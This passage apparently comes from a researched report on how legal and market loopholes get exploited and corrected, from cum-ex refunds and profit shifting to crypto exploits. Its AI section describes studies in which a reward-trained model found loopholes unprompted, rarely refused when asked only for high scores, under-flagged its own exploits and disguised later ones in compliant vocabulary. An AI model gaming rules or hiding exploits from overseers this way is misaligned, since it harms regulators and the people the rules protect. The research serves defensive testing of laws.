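The largest omission is profit that multinationals legally book in other countries. *Tax gap 2026* (Lacey, 2026) notes that the corporation tax gap does not include this profit. For example, a company can place its trademarks in a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its British branch pay to use them. The payment shifts profit from the British branch to the subsidiary.

In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), the economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated how much profit multinationals shift to tax havens by comparing profits with wages. In havens, foreign-owned companies earn far more profit per dollar of wages than local companies do, while in high-tax countries they earn less. Treating the excess as shifted profit, the economists concluded that 36% of the profits multinationals make outside their home countries end up in havens. In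 a follow-up, Wier and Zucman found almost the same share in 2019, despite a 2015 international agreement against profit shifting and the 2017 American tax reform. They estimated the loss at about 10% of the world's corporate tax revenue.

If the UK lost that share, the loss would be roughly £9bn a year, more than ten times HMRC's £0.7bn figure for avoidance. Other estimates are lower. In 2015 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put the global loss at between 4% and 10% of corporate tax revenue. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson have argued that some of the data researchers use count the same profits more than once. High profits in a haven can also have ordinary causes, such as a valuable patent developed there. Even the low estimates are large compared with HMRC's figure, and they include conduct that in many cases no court would reverse.

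### The cum-ex refunds

Correction failed badly with the "cum-ex" trades, in which traders sold shares with ("cum") the right to a dividend and delivered them without ("ex") it. Germany taxes dividends at source, so a company paying a €1m dividend might withhold €250,000 in tax, which some shareholders can then claim back.

1. Just before the dividend date, a trader sells shares he does not yet own to a buyer, with the dividend included.
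2. The company pays the dividend to the real owner, who receives €750,000 and a certificate for the tax.
3. The trader then obtains the shares, delivers them to the buyer, and pays €750,000 to make up for the missing dividend.
4. The buyer's bank treats this payment as a dividend and issues a second certificate, although nobody has paid any more tax.
5. Both claim a refund. The state has received €250,000 and pays out €500,000, and the participants share the extra.

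The German banking association warned the finance ministry about double certificates in 2002. A law that took effect in 2007 made German banks withhold tax on such sales but didn't cover foreign banks, so the traders moved their business there. The trades stopped only in 2012, when Germany changed which institution withholds the tax. Most estimates put the German loss at around €10bn. The newsroom CORRECTIV and its partners put worldwide losses from cum-ex and related trades at €150bn over two decades.

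Many participants said they had used a loophole. Germany's highest criminal court disagreed in 2021, about twenty years after the first trades, and held that claiming a refund of tax that nobody had paid was evasion. German courts have jailed several of the people involved and ordered the return of some of the money. Denmark, which lost about £1.4bn to similar claims, had less success. One of its courts sentenced the trader Sanjay Shah to 12 years in prison in 2024, but in October 2025 the High Court in London dismissed the Danish tax authority's claim against him and others for the money.

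Several of the usual limits were missing. The state paid refunds automatically, so the traders did not have to wait for a tax bill and dispute it. They could repeat the trade every dividend season with larger sums. No official compared the refunds with the tax received. A yearly average such as HMRC's is a poor guide to losses of this kind, because one undetected scheme can cost more than many years of ordinary avoidance.

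### What limits exploitation besides correction?

In *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), the American legal scholar Victor Fleischer examines why companies do not exploit every gap between a deal's economic substance and its legal treatment. Courts and anti-abuse rules are part of his answer, but he also gives weight to the expense and practical drawbacks of restructuring a deal. Someone has to find the gap and pay for advice, and the new structure may be worse for the business or so opaque that investors distrust it. The parties also have to rely on one another. In Britain, for example, some users of loan schemes who had never expected to repay the money faced demands for repayment from companies that had taken over the loans.

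Costs of this kind can prevent much exploitation without state action. Suppose 1,000 firms could each save £20,000 through a loophole, but each would have to pay £50,000 for advice to use it. None would use it, and the tax authority would keep the £20m. If the advice cost £1,000, every firm would gain by using the loophole, even with the same law and enforcement.

Social norms also limit exploitation. In 2012, after a public outcry and calls for a boycott, Starbucks promised to pay about £20m in British corporation tax over two years, more than the law required. Voters also put pressure on governments. According to the *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* (2026), citizens across the EU name action against avoidance and evasion as their top priority in tax policy. Yet governments tolerate some gaps for long periods because closing them would upset an ally or an industry. In January 2026, for instance,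 the countries behind a global minimum tax on large companies agreed to exempt American-owned groups from its main provisions.

It is hard to tell how much each of these contributes, because they usually change together. Between 2013–14 and 2018–19, the British government added penalties, demands for early payment and the loan charge, yet the number of known users of loan schemes rose. Promoters had found a cheap way to reach people through the companies that handled their pay. This suggests that cheaper access to customers outweighed stronger correction, but HMRC had also become better at finding users, which alone would raise the count.

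Scott Dyreng, Jeffrey Hoopes and Jaron Wilde came closer to isolating the effect of public pressure in *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* (2016). British law already required large companies to list all their subsidiaries, but many did not, and nobody enforced the rule until the charity ActionAid publicly challenged the FTSE 100 companies that had not complied. Those companies then disclosed more, avoided less tax and reduced their use of havens, compared with companies that had complied all along, even though the tax rules had not changed. They may still have feared that publicity would bring an audit, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of shame from the fear of enforcement.

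Business rates would allow another test. Any owner of an empty office can buy a scheme like the snail farms. If researchers found that few owners do so even where the local council never acts, correction could not explain their restraint. Interviews could then help show whether fees, distrust of the promoters or embarrassment had put the owners off. The best evidence on planning costs would come from a sharp fall in the price of advice while penalties and public attitudes stayed the same.

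## How much easier does AI make the search for loopholes?

AI makes loopholes much easier to find, and a model can find them without being asked. In a 2026 simulation, researchers trained a small open model only to score well under various sets of rules, and it rediscovered about three-fifths of the gaps that the real authorities had later closed. How much harm this will do is less certain. Someone who finds a loophole must still check that it works, use it and keep the proceeds, and the simulation had no courts that could stop them.

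### How SocioHack works

The simulation, SocioHack, comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, by Wei Liu, Xinyi Mou and colleagues. It contains 72 rule systems, 32 of which the researchers built from real regulations on subjects such as share trading by company insiders, bankruptcy and airline tickets. They removed the patches that had closed known loopholes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes. The last 20 have the same planted loopholes but use invented settings, such as a magical academy, where a model cannot rely on what it has read about real institutions.

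The model tested was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025 that is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. It saw the rules, the scoring criteria and the patches made so far. Its instructions were to earn a high score, with no mention of looking for loopholes. In the airline system, for example, it planned trips for a traveller who gained one point for every dollar saved and 50 for reaching the destination. It trained on each system for ten rounds of four steps each.

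1. The model wrote six plans in ordinary language.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, worked out which actions each plan involved. It then calculated a score from rules about their consequences, which the first model could not see.
3. Each plan earned a reward, and training made the model more likely to write plans like those with above-average rewards.
4. Gemini turned each successful exploit into a patch, which joined the rules for the next round.

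A plan that broke a patch earned nothing. For any other valid plan,

reward = e + q

where e is 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it did not, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to the plan's rank among the six. A plan that set a record and ranked first would earn 2. Since repeating a patched exploit earned nothing, the model had to keep looking for others.

### What the model found

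On average, the model's exploits matched 61.25% of the real patches in the 32 historical systems. Of the exploits it found there, 90.85% matched at least one real patch. Gemini did the matching, and its results agreed with human reviewers' judgments in 93 of the 100 cases they checked.

The researchers gave three other methods the same budget of 60 plans per system, without training the model. These are the shares of known loopholes that each method found:

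| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes in invented settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with rewards | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| 60 plans in one batch | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting, with patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Training helped most on the real regulations and gave no consistent advantage elsewhere. The second row may matter more, because an ordinary model finds around half of the loopholes when simply asked for 60 plans. A developer could not remove this ability just by choosing training rewards carefully. Four other open models also found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes after training, and one of them has only 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop.

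The real loopholes were public knowledge, so the models had probably read about some of them. Their results in invented settings suggest that memory doesn't fully explain their success, although the loopholes planted in those settings may be easier to spot than ones that arise by accident.

One of the airline plans matched nine of the ten real patches in its system. It recommended "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller books a cheap flight to a further city and gets off at the connection. It also advised taking only carry-on luggage, since the airline would send checked bags on to the final city, and keeping frequent flyer accounts off such bookings. The advice about frequent flyer accounts helps the traveller avoid notice, so it is closer to concealment than to a clever reading of the rules.

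Two common safeguards, refusal and self-review, did little. The model often refused when asked outright to hack the system and find a loophole, but almost never when asked for a high score. When asked to review its own exploits, it flagged only 37% as exploitative. It was better at spotting exploits that raised explicit legal or ethical issues than those that relied on unclear procedures.

In one system, loopholes were discovered in the same order as in the history of American drug-patent law. The Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984 governs the approval of cheap copies of brand-name drugs. If the brand-name company sues a would-be competitor over a patent, approval can stall for 30 months. Companies obtained several of these delays in a row until Congress limited them to one per application in 2003. Some also paid competitors to stay off the market, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that competition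 law applies to such payments.

The first patch in the simulation closed the loophole of repeated delays, and the next ones limited the payments. Later patches dealt with tactics that Congress has debated but not yet banned, such as moving patients to a slightly altered version of a drug to hold off competition. The real law took 29 years to complete the first two steps. The match is striking, but it comes from one system out of 32, and the real reforms were probably in the training data of both the model that found the exploits and the model that wrote the patches. Liu and colleagues call the order a tendency rather than a guarantee.

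### Do penalties and patches stop it?

The researchers also tested whether harsher penalties would discourage exploits. In a system about social media, for instance, a plan lost 100 points if the platform suspended the account. The researchers multiplied all such penalties by factors from 0 to 20. Higher penalties delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on the share of historical loopholes that the model eventually found.

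This is weak evidence about deterrence. Part of the reward depended on a plan's rank among the six, and none of it on the size of the plan's score, so a plan that lost 1,000 points could still earn a good reward if the other five lost more. A company, by contrast, would stay out if it expected to lose money. A larger fine also has no effect on an exploit that never triggers it, and the multiplier did not make the simulated authorities better at catching people.

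Liu and colleagues extended training from ten rounds to 100 in five of the systems, and the model kept finding new exploits to the end. In the drug-patent system, it found 64 exploits, and the rules had gained 58 patches by the end. Many of the later plans used the same mechanism as earlier ones but borrowed the patches' vocabulary, so they looked more compliant. The researchers attribute this to the patches, which often banned the visible result of an exploit and left its cause in place. JPMorgan's traders exploited the same weakness in the California tariff.

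The patches reduced what exploits could earn, but they made the rulebook much longer. The best scores came in the first dozen or so rounds in three of the systems and by round 50 in all five. In the final round, no plans passed in four systems, and 17% passed in the fifth. So the number of known exploits kept rising, while the gain from each new one tended to fall.

### What the simulation leaves out

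SocioHack applies its rules literally. Evelyn Gregory would have kept her tax saving in the simulation, because each of her steps complied with the Act and no patch yet covered them. The simulation has no judge who asks what a rule is for, and its patches include no general anti-abuse standard. It also has no way to take back gains, so the score from an exploit stands after a patch closes it. The researchers could test the effect of a judge and a general standard fairly easily by adding a clause like section 7701(o) to the starting rules and having another model apply it.

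In the simulation, the authorities notice every successful exploit and patch it before the next round. Real authorities can be much slower, as when the British government took about a decade to legislate against loan schemes. The plans were also never carried out, so no agent had to open an account, form a company or persuade a bank to take part. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of economic damage. For the loss formula, their experiment provides a lot of information about how many exploits there could be, but almost none about response time or the recovery share.

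### Legal zero-days

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, tested models on a more dangerous kind of legal flaw. In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that a program's makers do not know about, which leaves them no time to fix it before someone uses it. A legal zero-day must meet five criteria:

- It is a new discovery about how a law works or how several laws interact.
- It takes effect at once, without a lawsuit or an official decision.
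- It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute does not count.
- It seriously disrupts government or some other function of society.
- It takes weeks or months to put right.

Their main example is from Australia. Since 1901 the constitution has barred citizens of other countries from sitting in parliament. In 2017 people began to notice that several members held a second citizenship, some without knowing it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

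This case was not a loophole in the usual sense, because nobody followed the words of a rule to defeat its purpose. It is relevant because the harm began immediately and left no profit for a court to recover. An AI system that found many such flaws could save them and use them when a government was trying to respond to an emergency, which is Sadler and Sherburn's greatest worry.

To measure this ability, lawyers made small changes to real laws on subjects such as food safety, data privacy and citizenship. Each change looked reasonable but stopped the law from working. One change narrowed definitions slightly, so that the law no longer covered conduct most people would expect to be illegal. The models received both versions and had to explain what would go wrong, as if reviewing a bill for Australia's parliamentary drafting office. An AI judge compared their answers with the lawyers' own.

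*Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes the version of the benchmark published in the journal *AI and Ethics*. It had nine puzzles, from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil. The best of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 10%. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.7%, and the other four scored between 1.9% and 5.2%. The margin of error for the top score was 13.5 percentage points, so the ranking means little. Four of the puzzles were never solved, and success rates on the other five ranged from 3% to 30%.

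These scores look very different from SocioHack's, but the tasks differ too. Each puzzle had only one accepted answer, while a model in SocioHack had 60 attempts and got credit for any of several known loopholes. The puzzles also required a model to work out the consequences of a definition across a long statute, which is harder than proposing a cheap way to fly. The models given the puzzles date from the first half of 2025 and had no tools or internet access. Diakopoulos expects any model to do much better with both, so the results are best read as an outdated lower limit.

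### Void rules in Germany

More recent evidence comes from laws in force. Germany's constitution lets parliament authorise the government to fill in the details of a statute by regulation, but each regulation must cite the provision that authorises it. Any part of the regulation that the citation does not cover is void. In *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, Ringe and Folkerts (2026) used language models to look for regulations with this defect and reported finding "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" that nobody had recorded before.

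One concerns the medical council that advises the government on occupational diseases. On 16 July 2026 the government changed the council's rules to make its working papers confidential. The power to regulate how the council is organised comes from subsection 1a of section 9 of the relevant social security statute. The government cited only subsection 1, which lets it decide which diseases count as occupational. If Ringe and Folkerts are right, the confidentiality rule is void, and anyone who wants the papers can argue that it does not bar access to them.

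The government clearly had the power to make this rule and only cited the wrong paragraph. A constitutional safeguard meant to stop ministers from exceeding their authority would therefore strike down a rule within that authority. The government could fix the mistake by reissuing the rule with the right citation. But a court would struggle to save the existing version by looking to its purpose, because the constitution makes correct citation a condition of validity. This case therefore differs from most exploits, which Ringe and Folkerts think courts handle through interpretation.

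Ringe and Folkerts also made the discovery quickly, publishing it fifteen weeks after the government adopted the change. They chose examples that they thought would do no serious harm, so the published cases are weak evidence of how damaging the others might be. Only a court could confirm that the provisions are void, and the models may have raised many false alarms.

### Who gains from cheaper search?

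The security expert Bruce Schneier has warned since 2021 that AI will find loopholes in tax codes and financial regulations the way it finds bugs in software. In *AI doesn't have to go rogue to break the world* (2026), he distinguishes two dangers. A person might give an AI the world's tax codes and ask it for profitable loopholes, or an AI might exploit a loophole by itself while doing an ordinary task. He considers the second worse because people might never learn it had happened, and he thinks society is not ready for either. He was more measured about the German findings in *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026), describing the research as "still in its early stages", though he is sure that more is coming.

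In *Posting Through the Singularity*, the Yale legal scholar Scott Shapiro (2026) also starts from software, specifically model checkers, which use mathematical logic to look for errors in other programs. Microsoft used one to catch the faulty drivers that made Windows crash. Shapiro expects machines that take rules more seriously than the rule-makers do to find loopholes before lawyers can.

Microsoft's model checker helped the defenders, however, because the company ran it before releasing the drivers. According to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, which summarise an interview with Shapiro, he sees it as inevitable that systems built to help people comply with the law will also help them exploit it. Whether loopholes are found faster than they are fixed then depends on who searches first and who can act on the results.

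Exploiters have several advantages. A company can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a government agency may need months to approve it. The law is public and changes slowly, so exploiters have years to search it, but the authorities often cannot see what the exploiters are doing. A legislature has to close every important gap because an exploiter needs only one. Even if drafters test a statute thoroughly in 2027, exploiters will be able to search it again with the models of 2028 and 2029.

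Governments have different strengths from the people they regulate. They set the rules for disputes, and can create specialist tribunals or demand disputed tax before the dispute is settled, as the UK does. They can also forbid an activity unless they have licensed it, which leaves much less room for creative compliance. Most have more money, and some may get access to the strongest models before the public does. They also choose when to publish a new law, so they can spend months searching a draft for loopholes in private.

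These strengths are most useful for a few important laws, such as rules on dangerous technology. No government could license every activity or set up a tribunal for every exemption. Much of the older law has survived without such protection only because avoiding it cost more in legal fees than it saved. Cheaper searches for loopholes threaten these many minor rules most, including exemptions like the one for English fish farms, and governments are least likely to spend money defending them.

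### Testing laws before they take effect

People already look for loopholes in new laws by hand. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), for example, describes strategies companies might use to get around the EU's AI Act. Liu and colleagues propose that governments use reward-trained models for the same purpose, because their model found over half of the amendments, which had often been made only after people exploited the loopholes. Diakopoulos wants governments to scan existing statutes as well as drafts. Ringe and Folkerts also think lawmakers may have to use advanced AI to make legislation more robust.

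Researchers have tried two ways of using AI to find tax loopholes. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, translate legal text into a formal language that a planning program can read, so that the program can look for schemes before taxpayers do. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, asked language models to check known American tax strategies, complete partial ones and invent new ones. One model produced a strategy that appeared to be new. The researchers hope this work will help tax agencies, but a tax adviser could run the same search.

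To see how much testing could help, suppose a draft contains 100 loopholes and any search has a 61% chance of finding each one, roughly SocioHack's rate. Without a test, exploiters would find 61. If the government searched first and closed everything it found, 39 would remain, and exploiters would find about 24 of those. Exploiters with a better model that found 90% would find about 35, compared with 90 if the government hadn't tested the draft.

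The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides used similar models, they would tend to miss the same loopholes, and exploiters would find fewer than 24. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that each patch works, and the 100-round runs suggest that many patches would block one version of an exploit but leave a slightly different version open.

Liu and colleagues confirmed that most of their model's exploits were genuine by comparing them with past amendments. A new draft also has no amendments to compare against, so a drafter would have to ask an expert to check each loophole the AI reports. The lawyers who would do this checking may not have time, because AI is already adding to their work. Congressional staff now use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, and *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that the lawyers who correct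 these bills say it takes longer than drafting the bills themselves would.

### Which costs does AI remove?

The cost of search has fallen furthest. In the test by Sadler and Sherburn, o3 attempted each of the nine puzzles ten times, for a total of $24. It produced six correct answers at $4 each, far less than a lawyer would charge to read one of the statutes.

But o3 also gave 84 wrong answers, and somebody had to tell them apart from the six correct ones. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs half an hour to check each answer. Checking all 90 would cost $13,500, or $2,250 for each real flaw. Better models will reduce this cost by making fewer mistakes, but for now checking costs much more than the search.

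Exploiters can check whether some exploits work by trying them, without asking a lawyer. JPMorgan's traders could tell from the market's payments whether a bid had worked. Cum-ex traders received their refunds automatically. The SocioHack model had a simulator that scored every plan within each round. AI should speed up exploitation most in settings like these, where a system pays out by formula and an agent can test hundreds of ideas before anyone looks at the results.

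A tax scheme that has to survive in court is harder to test, since a ruling may take seven years. Easier search helps the scheme's designers less in such cases, but it can still do damage. The snail farm organisers needed only a legal argument that took the council time to defeat, even if it was a weak one. Models can produce plausible arguments of that quality in large numbers, and a public body has to spend money answering each one.

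AI does less to remove the other obstacles that Fleischer identified. A restructured deal may still be bad for the business, and investors may still distrust it. Exploiters still need banks, counterparties and customers, and those who are caught may have to repay the money. An agent can take over some of the practical work, such as filling in forms and placing orders. But when each firm would save only a little, the price of advice alone can determine whether it uses a loophole.

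AI could also remove the need for promoters, on whom British disclosure rules largely depend. A business owner who gets a scheme from a language model pays no unusual fee and appears on no promoter's client list. A company that designs its own scheme must still report it, but it may never realise that it has one if it only asked an agent to reduce its costs and the agent found the loophole unprompted.

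## What has happened when automated trading outran its supervisors?

Stock exchanges have limited the damage from automated trading by pausing the market and cancelling the worst trades within hours. Blockchains have no routine way to do this, because trades become final almost at once. Blockchain users who recovered money mostly did so by rewriting the ledger or bargaining with the person who took it. Two American prosecutions of people who exploited such systems have so far failed. These markets are the closest real test for AI agents, because programs have long traded faster than anyone could supervise them.

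### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The main American share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5% to 6% in minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official summary quoted by TraderPlanet. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to an automated order from the fund manager Waddell & Reed. Its program was set to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1bn, at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold even faster.

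| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 | The futures price begins to drop steeply |
| 2:45 | The futures exchange, CME, automatically pauses trading for five seconds, and the price then starts to recover |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares collapse, and a few trade at one cent or at $100,000 |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |
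| After the close | The stock exchanges agree to cancel the most extreme trades |

In a response reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME credits its five-second pause in futures trading with letting buyers return and starting the recovery. CME had an interest in that explanation, but the timing supports it. The pause did not cover individual shares, which traded on other exchanges and kept falling after futures steadied.

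The strangest prices came from a loophole. Market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell a share, had to quote prices continuously. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that some met this duty with "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. When the real buyers withdrew, automated sell orders reached the stub quotes. The SEC banned such quotes later that year.

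### Cancelling the trades

The exchanges and FINRA, which supervises American brokers, cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the price at 2:40. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities met this test. If a share traded at $40 at 2:40, they cancelled any sale below $16. An investor who had sold at $15.50 got the shares back, but one who had sold at $16.50 was left with $23.50 a share less than the 2:40 price. FOW points out that they left in place many more trades at badly depressed prices.

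The exchanges could act the same day because they knew who had traded and had a central record of every trade. Only member brokers could trade on an exchange, and they had already accepted rules that let the exchange cancel "clearly erroneous" trades. Shares and cash did not change hands until three business days after a trade, so nobody had to recover money already paid. Since May 2024 most American shares have settled after one business day, which still leaves time to decide the same evening.

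Cancelling trades can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader buys a share 65% below its earlier price and sells a similar one elsewhere to lock in the profit. If an exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader is left with a sale that could lose money. Traders who fear this may stop buying during a crash, when buyers are most needed. Many complained that the exchanges had chosen the 60% threshold through an opaque process, according to Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). In September 2010 the SEC approved more objective thresholds.

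The drawback of clear thresholds for cancelling trades is that mistaken trades can stand, as happened to the broker Knight Capital in August 2012. Its faulty software traded almost 400 million shares by mistake in 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460m. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, because the prices of the others had not moved far enough to qualify. The firms that had traded with Knight could rely on their remaining deals, but Knight needed a rescue from investors within days.

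### Price bands and halts

Regulators also tried to prevent extreme trades, so that exchanges would have fewer to cancel. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* supported plans to add upper and lower price limits, which would stop orders from being filled at stub quotes.

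Those limits took effect in April 2013. For most large companies, they normally block trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If a share's price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Separate halts stop the whole market when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020.

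Trading halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual securities almost 1,300 times. Many of these securities were funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading.

Punishment took much longer than any of these measures. In April 2015, almost five years after the flash crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. On the day of the crash and at other times, he had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in the United States in 2016 and agreed to hand over $12.9m in profits. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

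### Quoine v B2C2

A platform that reverses trades without a clear right to do so can lose in court. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, where the trading firm B2C2 used a program to trade bitcoin and ether. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the software that brought in prices from other exchanges. Most orders disappeared from the platform. Quoine's software then wrongly calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money could no longer cover their debts, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

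That price came from B2C2, whose co-founder, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case the program ran short of market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid around 250 times the market price. B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its contract with B2C2 described completed trades as irreversible. A notice on its website warned that it might cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the courts held that this notice was not part of the contract. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of four judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal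 issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) explains that the error in Quoine's own software did not excuse the reversal. American exchanges had also reversed trades in 2010, but their members had agreed beforehand that they could.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake. This doctrine can release a party from a contract if that party made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew about it. According to Kingsley Napley, the customers had honestly believed that the platform's safeguards would prevent such trades. But programs had made the trades on both sides, so it was not obvious whose knowledge should count as B2C2's.

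The courts examined what Boonen had known, because he wrote B2C2's program. The Court of Appeal asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that mistake. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the court considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the contract was formed, while the trial judge had looked only at the time of writing. Boonen had chosen the price to protect B2C2 if its data failed, not to trap anyone, so Quoine lost on this point as well. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought any reasonable trader who saw the trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

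The majority's approach suits software like B2C2's, which always responds to the same data in the same way, because the programmer can foresee roughly what it will do. It fits AI agents less well, because an agent could find an absurd price on its own months after its developer trained it, and a court that examined only the developer's knowledge would find that the developer knew nothing about it. The trial judge in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Singapore International Commercial Court, 2019) expected the law to develop as disputes about more autonomous systems arose.

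The delay also affected the remedy. By the time of the trial ruling, the price of bitcoin had more than tripled, so the judge refused to order Quoine to return the coins and left B2C2 to claim damages.

### The DAO

Quoine controlled its customers' accounts, but no operator has that control over a blockchain, which is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Programs stored on a blockchain, called smart contracts, can hold money and pay it out automatically. One of these was The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain that raised about $150m worth of ether in 2016. Its published terms gave the code priority over any description of the code.

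The code paid a departing member before setting that member's balance to zero. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited this flaw with a program that requested another payment each time one arrived. Someone with a balance of 100 ether could collect 1,000 by making the request ten times. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50m, within hours. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in an open letter that the money was lawfully earned because the code had allowed every payment.

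Another part of The DAO's code saved its investors by keeping withdrawn money in a new fund for at least 27 days. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety. Ethereum's developers planned to block the attacker's transactions, but dropped the plan after other programmers found that it would expose the whole network to attack. They then proposed rewriting the ledger to move the ether into a refund contract. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% of the vote was in favour, although the voters held only around 5% of all ether.

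Most of the network switched to the rewritten ledger on 20 July, 33 days after the attack, and investors could reclaim nearly all their ether. A minority thought nobody should alter a blockchain to rescue a bad investment, so they kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still held coins worth millions of dollars.

Ethereum has not rewritten its ledger for a theft since. When hackers stole about $1.5bn from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, some people called for another reversal, but developers replied that too many unrelated transactions now depended on one another. Smaller networks still use the method. Gnosis Chain changed its ledger to recover $9m lost in a hack, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

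### Mango Markets

Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts, let users borrow against the market value of their holdings. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts and traded with himself in contracts tied to Mango's own token, MNGO. He then bought the token on other exchanges, which raised its price more than tenfold in under an hour. The software valued his contracts at the new price and let him borrow about $110m of other users' deposits.

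Mango's developers paused the platform, but the money was gone. Within days, Mango's users voted for a deal in which Eisenberg returned about $67m and kept the rest, and they agreed not to file criminal complaints against him. They recovered about 60% of the money, far sooner than a court could have ordered it. The deal did not bind prosecutors, who had him arrested that December.

A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported. He set aside the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in New York, although Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no false statement. Mango had no rule against manipulation and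 no formal requirement to repay a loan, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). Mango's software had also measured the collateral's value itself.

Prosecutors appealed, and filed their main arguments on 22 December 2025. They contend that to "borrow" means to take something intending to repay it, and they cite the instructions in Mango's user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. The guide is their better argument, because it shows the lending function's purpose without relying on a dictionary definition. But a court could still decide that a guide explaining how the software works is not a promise by everyone who uses it. The appeal appears to be undecided.

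### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno made about $25m in 12 seconds at the expense of trading bots that profited from other people's trades. When such a bot detects that someone is about to buy a token on Ethereum, it buys first, which raises the price the customer pays, and then immediately sells. The brothers ran validators, computers that take turns adding a block of transactions to the ledger, and used one to trap the bots.

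1. They announced purchases of some rarely traded tokens. The bots responded with orders to buy about $25m of these tokens first.
2. Software called MEV-Boost normally hides a block's contents until the validator has signed it, so that the validator cannot tamper with the transactions. The brothers sent an invalid signature, and a flaw in the software revealed the contents anyway.
3. They rebuilt the block. The bots' purchases still went through, but the brothers now sold tokens instead of buying them.
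4. The bots were left with tokens that were almost worthless.

Ethereum automatically penalised the validator for signing two versions of the block. The penalty was certain and immediate, but initially it was only about one ether, then worth less than $2,000, which was too small to deter the exploit. Flashbots, the company behind MEV-Boost, patched the flaw within about a day, but the patch did not recover the $25m.

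Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and money laundering in May 2024. Their trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict because the jury could not agree. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026. She accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, but ruled that prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation. She described Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and left open whether the brothers had acted morally or committed some other crime.

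The acquittal should be final. American prosecutors generally cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has failed to agree, because a second trial would put the defendants in jeopardy twice. In Eisenberg's case, by contrast, an appeals court could restore the jury's wire fraud verdict without another trial.

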